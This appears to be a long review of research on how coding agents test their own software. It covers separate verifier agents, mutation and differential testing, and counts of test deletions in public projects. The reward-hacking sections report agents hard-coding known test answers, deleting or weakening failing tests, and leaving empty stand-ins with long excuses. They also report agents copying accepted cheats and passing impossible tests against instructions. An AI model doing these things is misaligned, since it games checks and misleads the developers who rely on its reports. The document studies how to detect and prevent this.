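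Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, argue that an agent's tests should never count on their own as evidence that its software is ready for release. The agent may satisfy the tests it can see without doing what the user wanted. It may put one misreading into both code and tests. Or it may write correct code and test only part of it, so that a later change can break the rest unnoticed. They propose handing the testing to a separate agent, the verifier, which works in two phases:

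1. The verifier reads the specification and the names it needs to call the program, but not the code. It writes tests that nobody may change afterwards.
2. The verifier reads the code and adds tests aimed at its weak points.

The agent that wrote the program gets examples of failures but never sees the tests, and the verifier never repairs the code. A person approves a list of what the software must demonstrate and later decides whether to release the software. Sion and April don't claim that this process closes the gap between the specification and what people want. The verifier can only report ambiguities for a person to resolve.

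Their experiment tested only one part of this scheme, whether a separate verifier finds more faults. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small Python services, each with ten written requirements, and wrote its own tests. A second Sonnet session then tested the same services in the two phases. The researchers ran this process five times per service, then ran both sets of tests on versions with 46 planted faults in total. On average, the builder's tests caught 85.1% of the faults and the verifier's caught 95.4%. The verifier did better on 11 faults, the builder did better on one, and they tied on the other 34.

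None of those 11 faults involved a shared misreading, because the builder's finished programs passed every hidden test in all 15 runs. The verifier did better where the builder had written correct code but not tested it. For example, the builder correctly tied the keys that prevent double payments to a user rather than to a login session, but none of its own tests checked this. Sion and April say they observed only this third kind of failure. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that a fresh session tests more of the program, but it doesn't show whether such a session understands the request better.

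The verifier's questions may be more useful against misreadings than its tests. When it worked from the specification alone, it raised at least one open question in 91% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left five points open in one service, and the verifier often noticed two of them, including whether an empty payment key is valid. The builder never raised either. No agent asked whether an administrator may read other people's documents. For the shop, a question like "does the thirtieth day count?" would help more than another test, because someone who knows the intended rule would answer it.

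Separate tests also cause false alarms. Only about 1% to 2% of the verifiers' tests expected incorrect behavior, but a rule blocking release after any failure would have stopped a correct program in 8 of the 15 runs. The original count was higher, at 14, mostly because the researchers' own software ran one common kind of pytest test incorrectly. A builder exposed the problem by refusing to change its code after those failures.

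*EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used harder tasks, on which the agent writing the code is often wrong. One agent reads a bug report and the faulty project and writes a test. If the test fails on the faulty project, the harness accepts it and prevents further changes to it. Another agent then repairs the code and can revise the repair up to five times. The researchers ran this on SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5.6 and with Qwen-3.5-35B, a much smaller model.

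| Model repairing the code | Source of the test | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | No test | 61.2% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 57.3% |
| Qwen | GPT-5.6 | 65.3% |
| Qwen | The benchmark's hidden tests | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.6 | No test | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | GPT-5.6 | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.6 | The benchmark's hidden tests | 89.7% |

Separating testing from repair made Qwen worse. It wrote a test that failed on the faulty project and passed on the developers' fix in only 22.2% of tasks, compared with 87.8% for GPT-5.6. A test can fail on faulty code for the wrong reason, and an agent that has to make it pass may then spoil a good repair.

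GPT-5.6 did gain from tests written in a separate session, about half as much as from the benchmark's own tests. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, it gained only 0.7 of a possible 11.8 points. Tao and colleagues suggest that one focused test covers too little of those tasks. They also trained Qwen separately for writing tests and repairing code, which raised its success at writing tests to 62.2% and the share of tasks solved to 72.6%. Most of the increase in tasks solved came from better repairs, since the trained repair agent solved 68.3% without any test.

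These gains don't show that the separate agent corrected misreadings, because a good test also catches ordinary coding mistakes. Tao and colleagues warn that the two agents can share a mistaken interpretation of the bug report.

### A different model

A second model helps to the extent that it misses different things. Suppose two reviewers each miss a fraction *m* of the mistakes, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*. Then

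P(both miss) = *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

If each misses 30%, both miss 9% when their misses are unrelated, 19.5% when their misses have a correlation of 0.5, and 30% when they always miss the same ones.

Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, argues that AI code review is often close to that last case. A reviewer with no specification can only compare the code with itself, and models trained on similar data have similar blind spots. Using a different model makes the errors less alike, but the reviewer still needs an outside statement of the intended behaviour to check the code against. Zietsman therefore wants teams to write executable specifications first, which are concrete scenarios that a program can run as tests.

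This argument rests mainly on the structure of the process, with support from three small experiments. In each, models reviewed five Python functions that each contained one planted bug. Claude found textbook bugs, such as a wrong leap-year rule, every time, but did less well when the code broke a professional convention. In five attempts, it never noticed that a function interpolated interest rates linearly where bond markets use a logarithmic method. An earlier run of that experiment was discarded because comments in the code stated the conventions, which gave the reviewer a specification.

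The last experiment used four reviewers: Claude, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and Amazon Q, which also runs on a Claude model. One bug swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini found it in all five of its reviews, but the others never did, and Claude stated the swapped figures as the official rule. Another bug broke a medical coding rule that codes for the external cause of an injury can't be the main diagnosis. None of the four reviewers found it in a total of 20 reviews.

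Zietsman calls these results directional because the bugs were planted and the scenarios that caught all of them were written with those bugs in mind. The 20 misses also don't prove that the models had never learned the medical rule, since they may have learned it but failed to apply it. Still, the fuel example shows that a second model can help when it has correctly learned a rule that the first has wrong. No model can learn an unpublished rule from public training data, and the shop's return policy may well be unpublished.

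In the experiment by Sion and April, replacing the second Sonnet session with GPT-5.5 made fault detection worse. Sonnet did better on 13 faults, GPT-5.5 did better on none, and they tied on 33. But the experiment compared only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may be a weaker tester. Sonnet's programs also contained no misreadings, so a different model had none to correct. BOBA-Bench gives a better reason to expect some benefit from changing models, because its GPT reviewers accepted their own wrong programs more often than other models' wrong programs.

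### Tests from a list of rules

In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) tried giving the tester more information instead. They wrote small programming tasks whose short descriptions left out some edge cases. One description asked for a function that keeps a number between a lower and an upper limit, without saying what should happen if the lower limit is above the upper one. Two Claude models wrote the functions from these descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests without seeing the code, and the researchers changed only its prompt.

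| What the tester's prompt contained | Faulty programs caught, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The short description | 0 |
| The description, with a request for twice as many tests | 3 |
| The description, with a request to list the behaviours first | 2 |
| The description, with a request to test edge cases | 18 |
| The full rules in a paragraph | 27 |
| The full rules in a list, with one test for each | 30 |

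The models then repaired the programs that failed. With tests for edge cases, 60% of all the programs ended up correct, and with one test per rule, all of them did. The rules also prevented false alarms. On three trickier tasks, the tester that had to invent its own edge cases rejected correct code in 33% of checks, while the one with the rules never did. For a function that turns column numbers into spreadsheet letters, the tester without the rules treated column 0 as an error all three times, but the reference program returned an empty string.

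A tester with the full rules predictably catches more mistakes than one without them, because the models writing the code had never seen those rules. A user could have put them in the request. The more useful finding is that asking for more tests or for a plan instead of supplying the rules barely helped. When the researchers deleted the rules about invalid input, the number of mistakes caught fell from 30 to 6. Models could draft many of the rules from the short description, but they tended to leave out the ones that catch bugs. The models made no mistakes on eight tasks where the difficulty was the algorithm, so the rules could not help there.

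A wrong rule produces wrong tests. Haeri and Ghelichi added rules that endorsed existing bugs, and 15 of the 87 resulting tests expected the wrong answer. The correct rules were still on the list, so the tests based on those rules kept catching the bugs. If an agent wrote the shop's only rule about when the thirty days start and got it wrong, no other rule on the list would contradict it.

A tester who knows the correct rule can still miss a bug by choosing the wrong input. One rule required a list to be split into chunks of at least one item. The tester tried a size of 0, which the code already rejected, and missed that the code accepted −1. A test for "count from delivery" could miss the error in the same way if it used the return on 20 March, which both readings allow.

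### Breaking the code on purpose

Mutation testing, which Böckeler uses to judge her test suites, shows whether tests check anything. A tool makes a small change to the program, such as replacing `<=` with `<`, and runs the suite on the altered program, or mutant. If a test fails, the suite has "killed" the mutant. If every test passes, no test checks what changed. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed, excluding those that behave exactly like the original program.

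Suppose a tool does this to the agent's mistaken refund function, which counts from the purchase date. The order is again the one bought on 1 March and delivered on 8 March. The agent starts with two tests, one accepting a return on 20 March and one refusing a return on 5 April. Some mutants survive, so the agent adds two more tests, one accepting a return on 31 March and one refusing a return on 1 April.

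| Change to the function | With two tests | With four tests |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer yes | killed | killed |
| Always answer no | killed | killed |
| `<= 30` becomes `< 30` | survives | killed |
| `<= 30` becomes `<= 31` | survives | killed |
| `purchased_on` becomes `delivered_on` | killed | killed |

The score rises from 60% to 100%. A test file that only printed the results would have killed none of these mutants, so the tool would have exposed it. But the last mutant in the table is the correct program. It accepts the return on 5 April and so fails the agent's test, which requires a refusal, and the tool counts that failure as a success for the suite. The two new tests make matters slightly worse, because the one for 1 April also requires the program to refuse a refund that the shop owes.

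A benchmark can avoid this problem by discarding tests that fail on a program known to be correct. Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) did this for 165 command-line programs in *TestSuiteBench*. They gave agents a detailed specification of each program (median length about 5,600 words) and asked for a complete test suite. They then ran the valid tests on an average of 74 mutants per program, each of which broke one requirement. Separately, they had the same models write the programs.

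| Model | Tests that were valid | Mutants killed | Existing tests passed by the model's own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% | 65.4% |

The stronger models mostly understood the specifications, yet their test suites missed nearly half or more of the mutants. Some tests used inputs that were too simple. In one specification, a search command accepts several files, but Sol's test gave it only one, so a mutant that ignored the second file survived. Other tests checked the output too loosely. Opus's test had a program generate a script for the Elvish command shell and checked only that the result was long and mentioned some commands, so a mutant that produced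 a script for a different shell passed.

Egashira and colleagues also let Sol run the correct program while writing its tests, so it could look up any expected answer. The share of its tests that were valid rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the share of mutants they killed rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. A reference program removes misreadings from the tests, but the agent still has to decide which cases to try. Combining the test suites of three models raised the share of mutants killed only from 54%, for Opus alone, to 59%.

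These scores don't estimate how many real bugs the suites would catch, because the researchers designed the mutants to be hard to notice, and most fail only one test in the program's existing suite. But the specifications were unusually helpful. On 30 programs with extensive official documentation, Sol killed 25.5% of the mutants when given the researchers' specification and 4.0% when given the documentation.

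One wrong test is enough to make a suite reject correct code, so the high share of valid tests is consistent with BOBA-Bench, where at best 56% of the suites accepted the correct program. If each of 100 tests has a 96% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is only about 2%.

### Properties that must always hold

In property-based testing, a programmer states a property that should hold for every input, and a tool generates many inputs to try to find one that breaks it. For a sorting function, one property is that no item in the output is smaller than the item before it. The tool can check this without anyone working out the correct output for each list.

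The refund function has several properties of this kind. If the shop refuses a return on one day, it should refuse the same return on any later day. This is worth checking, but the mistaken function satisfies it too. Another property is that the answer must not change when only the purchase date changes and the delivery and return dates stay the same. The mistaken function would soon fail that check. But an agent working from the mistaken rule that the thirty days run from purchase would have no reason to write it, so the property would have to come from someone who knew the correct rule.

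When Haeri and Ghelichi asked the tester for properties instead of individual edge cases, it caught 28 of the 30 faulty programs without seeing the full rules, which was almost as good as one test per rule. But 2 of the 15 sets of properties rejected the correct program, because the tester had added a rule that "IIII" is not a Roman numeral. Many people would agree with that rule, but it was not in the specification.

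### The old version as the source of answers

Refactoring has an advantage over new work because the old program can supply the answers. In differential testing, a tool runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and reports any difference. *DiffTestGen* (2026), which has a language model write tests for this purpose, counts the two versions as different when their outputs differ or when they fail with different types of error. It also reruns each test and discards those whose results change between runs.

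In the earlier refactoring example, an agent replaced `days_since_delivery` with `order_age`, which counts from purchase, and deleted the test that failed. A comparison needs only a few lines:

```python
def same_answer(order, day):
    before = days_since_delivery(order, day) <= 30
    after = order_age(order, day) <= 30
    return before == after
```

For the order bought on 1 March and delivered on 8 March, the results are:

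| Return date | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March | accepts (day 12) | accepts (day 19) |
| 31 March | accepts (day 23) | accepts (day 30) |
| 1 April | accepts (day 24) | refuses (day 31) |
| 7 April | accepts (day 30) | refuses (day 37) |
| 8 April | refuses (day 31) | refuses (day 38) |

The versions give different results for the seven dates from 1 to 7 April. Someone can discover this without knowing the refund rule and without the colleague's test that the agent deleted, as long as the old code is still in the project's history.

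If the versions disagree on a fraction *d* of possible inputs, the chance that *n* random inputs all miss the difference is (1 − *d*)*ⁿ*. If the tool picks return dates at random from the 61 days beginning with the delivery, *d* is 7/61, so 20 picks all miss the difference about 9% of the time, and 100 picks about once in 200,000. But if the tool only generates orders that arrive on the day of purchase, the versions will agree no matter how many it tries.

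In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) applied this method to six models. They asked each model to simplify short Python programs or make them faster, and to return a program unchanged if it couldn't do so safely. They then compared the old and new versions on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs. Of the 3,538 refactorings they could analyse, 933 changed the program's behaviour. The rate ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral.

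The programs' existing tests passed 202 of those 933, or about 22%. One of the three sets of programs had far more tests per program than the others, but its tests missed about the same share. The models are old and had to answer in one attempt without running anything, so a current agent would probably break less. The share that existing tests miss is more likely to hold for current agents, because it depends on how thorough those tests are.

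*Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, cautions that a limited run without differences doesn't prove two versions are equivalent, though a single difference proves they aren't. An agent could also pass the comparison by leaving the program unchanged, so someone has to check that it did the refactoring.

Like any regression oracle, the comparison can't find faults that the old version already had. If the shop's original function had counted from purchase, a faithful refactoring would too, and customers would still lose refunds they were owed. If the agent corrected the mistake while refactoring, the tool would report differences on the same seven dates in April. These would look the same as the regression in the table, so someone who knew the rule would have to say which version was right.

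### A million old assertions

A team can also keep the old version's answers by reusing its test suite. Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, was 535,496 lines of Zig. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it to Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he did this in 11 days with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, running up to 64 copies at once.

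Bun's existing test suite, with about a million assertions, supplied the expected answers. The suite is written in TypeScript and doesn't depend on the language Bun itself is written in. Its tests could therefore stay unchanged, unlike Mark Striebeck's, which broke during his refactoring because they called functions that had moved. Sumner also asked for a close translation with as few changes in behaviour as possible, so a failing test probably pointed to a mistake in the port. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. A day and a half later, every test passed on Linux.

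In addition to the test suite, at least two other Claude sessions reviewed each piece of code. They saw the changes but not the reasoning behind them, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. These reviewers found bugs that the Rust compiler had accepted, including one that would have freed the same memory twice. When Sumner asked for all the code to compile, some agents put empty stand-ins in place of functions that wouldn't compile, and he had to tell the reviewers to reject workarounds that came with long excuses.

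According to Sumner, Claude Code has run on the Rust version since 17 June 2026 and "barely anyone noticed". Willison found the number of an unreleased Bun version in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that the port had shipped but doesn't show how many new bugs it contains. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so his account, though detailed, is not independent.

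Few projects have a test suite like Bun's, and even a very large suite covers only behaviour that somebody thought to test. Such a suite also helps little with new features, such as the refund rule when the shop first asked for it.

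## How often agents delete or weaken tests

A test suite like Bun's protects a project only if agents don't delete or weaken its tests. Researchers have used two methods to study how often agents do this. Some count changes to tests in public projects, where nobody recorded why a test disappeared. Others give an agent a reason to cheat and watch what it does. The motive is clearer in these experiments, but the situation is artificial.

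### Deleted tests in public projects

In public projects, agents seem to delete tests less often than people do. Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests*, compared 6,582 pull requests that developers made with a coding agent and 3,122 that people made without one. Similar shares of the two groups changed tests (42.9% and 40.0%). The researchers then read 633 of the pull requests that changed tests and noted what each one did. The table gives the share that changed the program too and did each of these things to tests:

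| What happened to tests | With an agent | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Added | 68.4% | 54.8% |
| Modified | 20.6% | 43.5% |
| Deleted | 0.9% | 4.8% |

The last row is based on only three pull requests with agents and 14 by people. The researchers also classified changes by file, so removing one test from a file of 20 tests would probably have counted as a modification.

*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, October 2026) is a larger comparison that fixes some of these problems. It examined 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java projects, including 18,375 pull requests that showed traces of an agent, and followed individual tests instead of files. It also compared agents with people within the same project and for changes of the same size. Agents are most common in projects that change their tests less often, so a comparison that pools all the projects partly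 reflects which projects use agents.

| Kind of test | People: pull requests that deleted one | Agents: pull requests that deleted one | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls code that the pull request also changed | 4.6% | 3.7% | 0.77 |
| Calls none of the code that the pull request changed | 7.2% | 4.6% | 0.61 |
| Belongs to a pull request that changed only tests | 8.1% | 4.6% | 0.51 |

These are estimates for a typical project. Agents also modified existing tests less often than people did and added new tests more often. Most deletions of unrelated tests happen in large changes. People delete an unrelated test in 14.2% of 1,000-line pull requests, and agents do so in 9.2%.

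The gap is smallest for tests that call the changed code. Milanese and colleagues point out that these deletions are often unavoidable, since removing a function means removing its tests. They suggest that agents delete tests mainly when the change requires it and tidy up less than people do, but they didn't check whether the tested functions had been removed.

But if an agent breaks the refund function and deletes the test that shows it, the deleted test also calls code that the agent has just changed. Some extra deletions of this kind would also narrow the gap, so the pattern is compatible with agents deleting tests that expose their mistakes.

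Two other 2026 studies cover only agents. Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026) found in *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* that the share of agents' pull requests with tests rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. They counted a pull request as having tests only if it added or modified a test file, so one that only deleted test files would count as having none. These figures therefore don't measure how often agents remove tests.

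Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, studied 64 merged Java pull requests in which agents had changed both code and tests, and measured the share of changed lines that the tests ran. In 41 of the pull requests, the agents' changes to the tests didn't increase that share. Excluding cases where the existing tests already ran every changed line, the agents had deleted 82 tests and added 31.

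All of these pull requests had test changes that added no coverage. Deleting tests can't add coverage, so the group was bound to contain many deletions, which may be why the result looks like the opposite of what Milanese and colleagues found. There were also so few pull requests that one or two big clean-ups could account for most of the 82. Among the corresponding Python pull requests, 12.4% deleted tests and 74.8% added some.

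None of these four studies counts test deletions in refactorings separately. Dipongkor and colleagues come closest. They studied 44 merged Python pull requests that were labelled as refactoring and changed both code and tests. The tests ran 46.6% of the changed lines with the agents' test changes and 42.9% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. If agents routinely deleted the tests for code they refactored, the percentage should have been lower with their test changes.

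These figures are weak evidence, though. Dipongkor and colleagues got the lower one by putting the old tests back without adapting them, and an old test that calls a renamed function crashes before it runs much code. Coverage also can't reveal a weakened test. If an agent changes `True` to `False` in the refund test, the test still runs the same lines.

### Weakened tests

Milanese and colleagues counted one blatant kind of weakening, where a pull request removed every check from a test. This happened to 0.79% of the tests agents modified (458 tests) and 0.49% of those people modified (1,658 tests).

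Agents look worse here, but a few pull requests account for many of the losses. When the researchers compared agents with people within each project, agents did far better in a typical project but worse in an estimated 22% of projects. Some of the tests may also have kept their checks in a helper function, where the count would miss them. The researchers conclude that they can't tell from their data whether agents weaken tests more often than developers do.

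Most weakened tests would still contain a check. The researchers record a rewritten check as one removed and one added, so the change from `True` to `False` would look the same as a legitimate update in their data. Agents removed or rewrote a check in 14.0% of the tests they modified, compared with 13.9% for people.

### Why counting deletions can't settle it

Suppose people and agents each make 1,000 pull requests, and 72 of the people's and 46 of the agents' delete a test, as in the middle row of the deletion table. The reasons below are invented:

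| Why the test went | People | Agents, if mostly honest | Agents, if often not |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was obsolete | 70 | 45 | 26 |
| It was inconvenient | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| Total | 72 | 46 | 46 |

In the last column, agents delete fewer tests than people do overall, but ten times as many tests that the project still needed. The published totals are consistent with either column. A low total may also have a downside, because obsolete tests may pile up if agents rarely delete them.

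Human developers also delete tests. In a 2012 study of six Java programs, cited by Milanese and colleagues, they deleted failing tests more often than they repaired them, usually because the tested code no longer existed.

Merged pull requests are also a filtered sample. A developer who sees an agent skip tests, as Striebeck did, can undo the change before anyone else sees it, and maintainers can reject pull requests where the problem remains. Haque and colleagues report that maintainers merged 85% of Codex's completed pull requests with tests but only 44% of those by another agent, Devin. It is unclear how well this filter works, because half of the agents' pull requests in the October comparison were merged within about 36 minutes, compared with nearly ten hours for people's, which leaves little time for careful review.

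Roughly, the share of merged pull requests with a wrongly removed test is

*c* × *g* × *m*

where *c* is the chance that a correct test stands in the agent's way, *g* is the chance that the agent then removes or weakens it, and *m* is how likely such a pull request is to be merged compared with an ordinary one. If *c* is 5%, *g* is 20% and *m* is one half, the result is 0.5%. It is also 0.5% if *c* is 1%, *g* is 50% and reviewers notice nothing. Counts from public projects can't separate these cases. Experiments can estimate *g*, because the researcher decides what stands in the agent's way.

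### Experiments that make cheating easy

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave three commercial agents 154 hard programming problems. Each agent worked in a folder with the problem, a file for its solution, the test cases and the script that ran them, and it could edit everything. To detect cheating, the researchers withheld up to ten test cases per problem, checked whether the agent had changed the test files, and asked other language models to judge the solution. A person reviewed whatever these methods flagged.

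For nine problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. The first three rows below cover the other 145.

| What the agent did | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited a test file | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Deleted a test file | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Built known test answers into the program | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Did the same on the nine faulty problems | 44.4% | 33.3% | 22.2% |

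Gemini was the only agent that touched the test files, and its programs were correct each time. Gabor and colleagues think it had learned to delete its own test files after finishing, and they don't count the deletions as cheating. Counting only deletions would have wrongly ranked Gemini as the worst offender.

The held-out tests sometimes failed programs that took no shortcuts but missed a rare case, and they passed three of Claude's programs that did rely on shortcuts. The best model judges made no mistakes on the 145 sound problems, but the whole set contained only 12 true cases.

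Agents cheated far more when the tests were faulty, though nine problems are too few for a precise rate. An agent might do the same when it wrongly believes a good test is faulty, and refactoring gives it many chances to make this mistake. The experiment doesn't show whether this happens during refactoring, because all nine problems asked for new programs.

The three agents' models date from 2025. A later version of the paper adds models up to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, run in a simpler harness, and finds no clear overall trend in cheating. Cheating became rarer across Anthropic's successive reasoning models, but the newer ones may just cheat on harder problems than these instead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stood out for cheating on the sound problems. Milanese and colleagues cite two sources for agents editing or deleting failing tests, and one is Anthropic's system card for that model.

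The rate in any such experiment depends on whether the agent could have succeeded honestly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) notes that its own tasks have honest solutions, while those in ImpossibleBench have none. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses hidden tests to look for the same behaviour in longer projects.

### When another agent has already cheated

The highest figure comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), a Harvard Business School preprint. It reports 17 experiments on programming problems that each had one faulty test, which correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, so an honest agent had to accept the failure or report the test.

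GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Other agents worked in teams with a shared record of one another's code, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

The experiment shows how readily an agent will break a rule to make a test pass, which is only indirect evidence about *g*. It doesn't measure how often agents delete tests, because the agents left the faulty test alone and wrote code to satisfy it.

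The result also depends heavily on the model:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid mentions another study in which an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may change with the setting.

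Small changes in wording also had large effects. Telling a single agent that code passing the visible tests would be accepted raised cheating from 4 of 68 cases to 30. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added to tell agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Agents copied 48 of 84 cheats written by other agents, but only 11 of 84 written by the experimenters.

A correctly run repeat of the experiment with a different model, or with home-made cheats, could therefore show little or no copying. That would contradict a claim that agents in general copy cheats 94% of the time, but not Vaid's result for Luna. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) tested 14 models and also found that cheats pass from one coding agent to another, but the agents that supplied the cheats had been trained to produce them.

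The acceptance label's effect may extend to ordinary projects, because a codebase is also a record of accepted work. If maintainers have merged tests that were skipped or stripped of their checks, an agent that reads those tests may take them as permission to do the same. These experiments did not test that directly.

### A measurement that would settle it

Researchers could find out how often agents remove tests that a project still needs by extending the check a careful reviewer would make:

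1. Collect pull requests in which a test disappeared or changed, including ones that maintainers rejected.
2. Restore the old version of each test, correcting only names and locations.
3. Run it on the final program.
4. For each failure, ask someone who knows the project whether the program should still do what the test checked.
5. Count the cases where the answer is yes, and do the same for pull requests that people wrote without an agent.

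The colleague's refund test would count, because it fails on the merged date function and the shop still owes the refund. A deleted duplicate test would pass, so it would not count. A test of a feature the shop had abandoned would fail, but step 4 would exclude it.

Much of what is needed to measure how often agents delete tests wrongly already exists. Milanese and colleagues have matched renamed tests across versions and run the test suites before and after 3,619 pull requests, 1,552 of them involving agents. At the deletion rates they found, perhaps 100 of those 1,552 deleted a test. If ten of the 100 did so wrongly, the 95% confidence interval for the share of wrongful deletions would be about 5% to 18%, which is wide but still useful.

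Step 4 takes the most effort because a person has to judge every failure. Refactorings would be a sensible place to start, because the answer for them should nearly always be yes.

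## What read-only and hidden tests prevent, and what they cost

A team can stop an agent from removing tests without knowing how often agents do it. It can make the tests read-only, so the agent can see and run them but not change them. It can also hide some tests, so the agent can neither see nor change them. Both measures prevent some failures but make others harder to fix.

| What goes wrong | Editable tests | Read-only tests | Hidden tests |
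|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads the request | A correct test fails, unless the agent changes it | A correct test fails, and the agent can learn the rule by reading it | A correct test fails, but the agent finds out only if someone passes on the result |
| The agent removes or weakens a test | Nothing stops it | The lock stops it | The agent has no access to the test |
| The agent fits its code to the test cases | It can see the cases | It can still see the cases | It has to guess the cases |
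| The test itself is wrong | The agent can fix it, but may also "fix" a correct one | Correct code fails, and the agent can say why | Correct code fails, and the agent can't see why |

The colleague's refund test expects `True` for the order delivered on 8 March and returned on 5 April. If the shop makes the test read-only, an agent that is about to count the thirty days from purchase can read it, do the subtraction and realise that the shop counts from delivery. The agent can't get that hint from a hidden test, so hiding tests has a drawback even when nobody cheats.

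But an agent that can read a test can also write code for that one case. It could keep counting from purchase and add a line that approves any return on 5 April. Every visible test would pass, but the shop would still refuse a customer who returned the same order a day later. A hidden test with a different return date would expose this.

### A lock preserves mistakes too

If the agent misread the refund rule before writing the test, the test has the wrong expected answer, `False`, and locking the file preserves that error. When a later session corrects the refund function, the test fails, and because the agent isn't allowed to change the test, the easiest way to make the suite pass again is to put the mistake back in the function.

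So a team should find out who supplied the expected answer before it locks a test. Sion and April want to freeze the tests that their separate verifier writes from the specification. That would stop the builder from tampering with them, but it would also preserve anything the verifier misread. A safer policy would protect only tests that a person has checked, or whose answers come from a trusted source such as an old version of the program. The agent could keep its own tests in another folder, change them freely and use them to catch slips. They would join the protected set only after someone who knows the rule has checked the expected answers.

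Locking an existing test suite can also be unsafe, because some of its tests may enforce faults. In the experiment by Charoosaei and colleagues, most of the tests that enforced a planted fault still did so after dozens of later pull requests, and a lock would have made them more likely to remain.

### Keeping tests out of reach

The simplest way to lock the tests is with file permissions. The team runs the agent under an account that can read the test folder but not write to it. A different account has to own the files, because an owner can change their permissions. The lock should also cover the settings, helper files and sample data that the tests rely on, since an agent can change a test's result by editing those instead of the test.

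Alternatively, the team can let the agent edit the tests and then ignore the edits. Before the run that decides whether the work is finished, a script replaces the test folder with a protected copy. The agent can skip a slow test while it works without affecting the final result. But the script also undoes legitimate changes. In Striebeck's refactoring, it would have restored every call to the old functions.

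Restored tests may still run on a machine that the agent has been changing for hours. Grading on a separate machine avoids this. For BOBA-Bench, Cuadron and Gupta put the grader in its own container, an isolated environment for running software, and gave it only the agent's committed code.

*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes SplitBench, a system that runs the agent's program in a fresh environment that never contains the expected answers. A trusted program outside that environment sends in each input, receives the output and compares it with the expected answer. Coding agents converted 180 of 202 existing benchmark tasks to this design, at a median cost of about $10 each. The converted tasks gave the same verdict as the original graders on 98.7% of attempts. When the researchers had agents try to get wrong work accepted, SplitBench rejected 75% of their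 completed attempts. Most of the others were accepted because the original tests were weak, which isolation can't fix.

An ordinary team probably doesn't need so much machinery and can get some protection from an alarm that compares the tests that ran before and after a change. The alarm should compare names as well as totals, because an agent that deletes one test and adds two raises the total from 200 to 201. It should also count skipped tests as missing. But it can't detect `True` changed to `False` inside a test, and it will go off when someone rightly deletes an obsolete test.

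Code-hosting services such as GitHub can also require a named person to approve changes to particular files before they are merged into the shared codebase. This covers every kind of edit to a test, as long as the person reads the edit.

### Tests that contradict the request

A locked test prevents tampering, but an agent that can't edit the test may look for another way to pass. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) studied this with tests that no correct program could pass. They took tasks from two existing benchmarks and had a model change the tests to contradict the written request. In one version of each task, a single expected answer is wrong, as if a refund test required the shop to refuse a return 28 days after delivery. In the other, two checks contradict each other.

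The agents were instructed to follow the request, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. An agent could pass only by breaking these instructions, so the researchers counted every pass as cheating. They used 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 shorter programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests contained one wrong answer and 54% of those whose tests contradicted each other. On the short problems with one wrong answer in the tests, it cheated only 2.9% of the time. All eight models in the experiment came out in 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. The effect of changing an agent's access to the tests is more likely to hold for newer models.

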